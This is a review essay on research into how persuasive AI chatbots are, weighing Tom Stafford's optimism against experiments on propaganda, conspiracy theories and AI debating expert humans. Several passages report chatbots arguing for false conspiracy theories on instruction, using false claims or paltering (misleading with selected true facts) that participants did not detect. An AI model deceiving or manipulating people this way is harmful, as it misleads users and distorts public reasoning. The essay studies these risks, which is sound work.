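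Stafford finds support in the work of David Broockman, who studies political persuasion and thinks campaigns put too much effort into personalising messages and too little into testing them. Some adverts are much more persuasive than others, but Broockman and colleagues found that political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which ones, and didn't agree with each other either. Stafford concludes that campaigners should look for messages that persuade everyone.

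Traits sometimes matter. According to a press account quoted by a reader of Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human opponents in a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues when neither side knew anything about the other. When the debaters received basic demographic information about their opponents, GPT-4 out-argued the humans 64% of the time. This may be as much because people use such information poorly as because the information is powerful. Still, a debater who can choose among many arguments may get more out of knowing someone's age or politics than an advertiser with a few fixed slogans would.

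Answering people's reasons is much closer to what Mercier and Sperber think reasoning is for, and the conspiracy studies offer some support for this approach. In the breaking-news experiments, debunking dialogues worked better than a fact-checked list, but they were also interactive, so the comparison doesn't show how much answering a person's own reasons helped. Brand and Stafford's vaccine experiment is evidence against the approach, since letting people choose which worries to read about made no difference.

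Any chatbot also responds to what the user types, so in the British study even a model with no special information about a participant could answer that person's objections as they came up. The small benefit of personalisation was in addition to this, so it doesn't measure the effect of responding to people at all.

Personalising by reasons can do harm, because a chatbot can also target someone's reasons for holding a true belief. But the person can see what the chatbot is replying to and can respond, which is harder with an advert chosen using a personality score they may not know about.

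### The stricter standard for propaganda

Stafford was much more critical of an earlier study with a gloomier message. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), he reviewed a paper of the same name by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues. They took real propaganda articles on six controversial topics and used GPT-3, an early LLM, to write imitations of about 100 to 300 words. In December 2021 they tested the articles on 8,221 American adults. Some rated their agreement with an article's main claim without reading anything, while others rated it after reading either the original propaganda or GPT-3's version. Reading propaganda roughly doubled the share who agreed, and the originals did only slightly better than the imitations.

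Stafford praised the paper's rigour and was 90% sure he would get the same result if he repeated the study, but he objected to the researchers' interpretation of it. The participants were people clicking through screens of text for a survey company, and probably didn't care much about the issues. Some read an article saying that something was true, and the researchers asked right afterwards whether they agreed. Saying yes might be a demand effect, or a sensible response from someone with no strong view. He called professed agreement "a very superficial measure". He wrote that worries about propaganda concern effects that last, make people abandon old beliefs for new ones, or lead them to do something that demands sacrifice, and that the study had tested none of these.

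He also cited Mercier, who argues that propaganda mostly encourages people to express and coordinate around what they already think, and that there is no good evidence that it persuades anyone.

Stafford admits several of the same weaknesses in his 2025 post. Self-reported changes of position might not last long or lead to much action. People who hear one side will usually hear the other, especially during an election, and whatever first led them to a belief is likely to reassert itself. In 2024 he concluded from these limits that the study was not evidence that propaganda persuades. In 2025 he treats them as a reason not to fear chatbots, but still counts the result as good news for human rationality. If agreement on a questionnaire is too superficial to show that propaganda changes minds, it should also be too superficial to show that reasons change minds.

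Part of this difference in treatment is justified. Goldstein and colleagues compared reading an article with reading nothing, so a demand effect could account for much of the gap. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared strategies with each other. Participants could guess which view the chatbot was arguing for whether it cited statistics or appealed to moral values, so guessing does not easily explain why statistics worked better. Their study is therefore reasonable evidence about which kind of message works best, even if it overstates how much people changed their minds.

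The propaganda is a problem for Stafford's optimism, though. He reproduced one of GPT-3's articles, picked at random, on American drone strikes. It is full of inconsistent figures. For example, it gives the average number of people killed as both seven a month and four a week. If articles like this one did change readers' minds, then factual-sounding claims can persuade people without being coherent, let alone accurate. If readers only professed to agree, as Stafford suspects, then people who say they agree with a chatbot may be doing the same.

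The conspiracy study is better evidence for Stafford's view, by the tests he set in 2024, than the two political studies he based his argument on. Costello and colleagues worked with beliefs people already held, and the change lasted. This also counts against his prediction that a belief's original causes will restore it, although the effect faded more in the later study of antisemitic conspiracy theories.

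None of this research meets his third test, a change in behaviour that requires some sacrifice, and Stafford has reason to doubt that behaviour would simply follow belief. In a project with Adinugroho and Bentall, he looked at whether conspiracy theories lead people to refuse vaccines or refusing vaccines leads people to conspiracy theories. In his slides on vaccine hesitancy, he concludes that actions affect beliefs as well as the reverse. If some people take up a conspiracy theory after refusing a vaccine, to make sense of what they have already done, a chatbot could talk them out of the theory and leave them just as unwilling to have the injection.

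## Where the optimism is disputed: truth, trust, power and everyday life

Stafford's reassurance depends on facts being hard to fake. In his December 2025 post, he wrote that all persuasion has to "work with the grain of reality". Someone may win people over against the facts for a while, but whoever's case best fits the truth has the advantage. He credits this to conversation between individuals and in small groups, the media, fact-checkers, and events people can see for themselves. The opposing worry is that a chatbot can make up facts faster than anyone can check them, and that an invented fact may persuade as well as a real one.

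### Arguing for a false theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that worry in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, first released as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The chatbot tried to debunk the theory in half the conversations and argued that it was true in the other half. Because everyone started undecided, the researchers could fairly compare how well it persuaded people in each direction. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

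| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise after promoting (points) | Fall after debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without its safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Unless the researchers asked for accuracy, neither promoting a conspiracy theory nor debunking one was reliably more persuasive. When the standard model promoted a theory, 23% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it debunked one. As in the British political study, inaccuracy did not make the chatbot noticeably less persuasive.

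Asking the chatbot to be accurate cut the promoting effect by about two-thirds and changed the debunking effect little. In 15% of the promoting conversations, the chatbot failed to argue for the theory. Often it started by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A fact-checker checking each claim in such a conversation might find nothing false.

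The instruction gave truth the advantage Stafford expects. The participants' own judgement did not.

There is more support for Stafford's faith in correction. After the dialogues promoting a belief, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants who had talked to the standard model also ended below their starting point, by 3 points. People can evidently give up a new false belief when they are shown what was wrong with it. But this correction came within minutes, addressed each person's own conversation, and included an admission of deception. Few people misled outside a study will get anything like it. The correction also came last, and nobody tested whether its effect would survive another dialogue promoting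 the belief.

In the first experiment, large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more after a debunking dialogue, compared with 7% after a promoting one. Some of that gap may come from the scale, since people started at about 55 and had more room to fall than to rise.

The other result comes from the fourth experiment, in which 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models and wrote a mock social media post before and after. Debunking reduced the share who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. Promoting the theory raised the share who would post in support by at most 9 points, and the rise was not statistically reliable for any of the models. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they say in public because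 spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view of reasoning as something people do in front of others, although nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

### Whether lying costs a chatbot its audience

Stafford considers a pessimistic forecast in which political camps compete to find convenient facts, then invent them, and finally take over the institutions that produce facts. He replies that some of this already happens without chatbots, and that "Some corruption isn't complete corruption." He also argues that persuasion depends on trust, so if models start spreading lies, they will lose their power to persuade as people learn not to believe them.

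Stafford asks readers to imagine the same alarm about books. Books persuade because they contain facts and arguments, so books full of lies could persuade anyone of anything. People have been able to write such books for thousands of years, and human reason has persisted, if imperfectly. He doesn't find this history entirely comforting, and mentions the religious wars of the seventeenth century as a reason to take new forms of persuasion seriously.

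Trust in generative AI rose in the short run even when the chatbot misled people. In the first of the conspiracy-promoting experiments, it rose by 0.52 of a point on a seven-point scale after a dialogue promoting a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after a debunking one. Participants also thought the promoting chatbot had stronger arguments, gave them more new information, and was more collaborative. They had chosen theories they half believed, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them while the promoting one could agree.

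The difference in trust is small, and in the second experiment it was not quite statistically reliable. A pooled analysis in the paper gives the advantage in trust to debunking, which contradicts the abstract. The size of the difference is the same, 0.09 of a standard deviation, so the researchers may have reversed the labels.

Participants gave these ratings before they learned of the deception, so the ratings don't refute Stafford's prediction about what happens once people find out. But they suggest that people won't find out from the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues saw the same problem in their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up".

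The warning therefore has to come from somewhere else, and here the comparison with books is weaker than it looks. A critic can read a book and alert its other readers because they all get the same text, whereas a chatbot can tell each person something different in private. Researchers can question a model themselves, but they usually can't see what it has told other people.

Some evidence suggests that people learn caution. Across the four conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less than others, although they may differ in other ways too. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, which supports Stafford's view that persuasion depends on trust, but this was true in both directions. If deceptive chatbots made the public distrust AI in general, honest debunking chatbots would also lose influence.

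Distrust doesn't always follow from inaccuracy, either. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) drew on their analysis of the transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy study. Some participants resisted the chatbot because they believed liberals program all such systems, and others thought it naive for believing official sources. Stafford's mechanism can protect the truth only if people withdraw their trust from models that lie, but these participants distrusted a chatbot whose claims a fact-checker had found almost entirely accurate.

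### Who gains when AI out-argues experts

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

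| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but were not reliably more persuasive. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

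The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Stafford's December doubts about "superhuman" persuasion therefore hold only when the models work at human speed. At that speed they were no more persuasive than the debaters, which suggests that the models have no special technique.

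Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a more demanding standard, under which AI persuasion is superhuman only if it exceeds that of the best diplomats, comedians and politicians. The standard also covers deception, building relationships and capturing attention, none of which a text debate about policy tests very well.

Stafford replied to the new findings in a June 2026 post, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Panic?* In the passages Techdirt quotes, he repeats that persuasion by facts is good news and involves no "sinister magic". He adds that if persuasion requires evidence, what people can come to believe will ultimately depend on "what can reasonably be claimed about reality".

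The data only partly support that account. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why quantity matters. Each claim may add to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or the length alone may impress people. Long, rapid replies may also leave people less chance to object.

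In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small version of the sacrifice Stafford had asked for in 2024, but it does involve giving up money rather than only answering a questionnaire.

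If machines can out-argue experts, power may go to whoever has the best machines. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The richest companies, campaigns and governments could use the best systems to increase the influence they already have. Even if everyone had equal access, developers could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

The last of the conspiracy-promoting experiments shows how much a developer's choices can matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 nearly always tried to promote a theory when instructed to, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, tried in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. This protected people from a falsehood, but a company could use the same control to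 stop its models from making sound arguments that the company dislikes.

Stafford's argument about human reasonableness doesn't address this concern, because people can reason well about the facts they are given while someone else chooses those facts. He came closest to answering it in December, when he argued that models have to work with the same facts as spin doctors and politicians, so society already has ways to deal with them. Fact-checkers and opponents help against invented claims, but they would find it harder to notice an argument that every major model left out.

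Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals, so it would not necessarily concentrate power. The public might also be better informed, but that depends on the model, since some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### Outside the laboratory

Stafford's better answer to fears about mass persuasion is that people have to pay attention first. In the June post, as Techdirt quotes it, he argues that people have a good deal of "native scepticism", an idea he takes from Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*. They resist persuasion to keep their views stable, and they can choose whether to open themselves to it. The conversations with AI and human persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, which he thinks may be more sincere engagement than most people give to opposing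 views in daily life. Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point about their own study.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers attention the harder problem. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with an LLM costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving is useful to a campaign but not transformative, because a chatbot lowers the cost of conversation without making people more willing to listen.

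Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, their effects should be visible, but finds no evidence of such effects. This argument counts somewhat against predictions of sudden upheaval, but less against gradual influence, because a shift of a few points spread over millions of private conversations would be hard to detect.

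The effects also fade with time. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared. In the earlier experiment with ChatGPT and vaccines, the modest drop in intentions to refuse a vaccine had already shrunk after a month. These results support Stafford's December prediction that whatever first led people to a view would reassert itself. The 2024 conspiracy study, where the change held for two months, now looks more like an exception, though its participants had discussed a belief of their own rather than a policy the researchers had chosen.

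Even so, people's natural scepticism may protect them less from chatbots than from advertisements. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, seeing little point in arguing with something whose mind they couldn't change, and the replies persuaded them more.

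This is awkward for Stafford, because Mercier and Sperber's theory relies on listeners to challenge what they hear. The result may not apply to beliefs people care about more. In the conspiracy experiments by Ballot and Boissin and their colleagues, calling the partner an AI did not make it more persuasive. The same attitude can also make people resist. One participant in the 2024 conspiracy study told the chatbot, "I can't argue with a computer", and remained unconvinced.

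Wardle and colleagues quote that remark as part of a wider criticism of the research. Most experiments define persuasion as a short-term change in attitude and measure it with a survey before and after, so we learn little from them about how people judge a chatbot's claims, whether they check them, or what they do later. An average can also hide people whose beliefs hardened, which Wardle and colleagues think may have happened to some of the angrier participants. They don't estimate how many, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how often corrections backfire.

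They also object that the researchers don't control the treatment, because a single paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words of chatbot text in the 2024 study, and no two participants read the same thing. Researchers can still use random assignment to measure such a chatbot's average effect, but not to explain why one conversation worked and another ended with the participant telling the chatbot to go away.

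Follow-up surveys can address some of this criticism, but they have mostly traced the effects of a single conversation that people were paid to have. In ordinary life, people choose to go to chatbots for help, and do so repeatedly. They may be less guarded than with a campaign advert, and weekly conversations could renew an effect that would otherwise fade within months. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.
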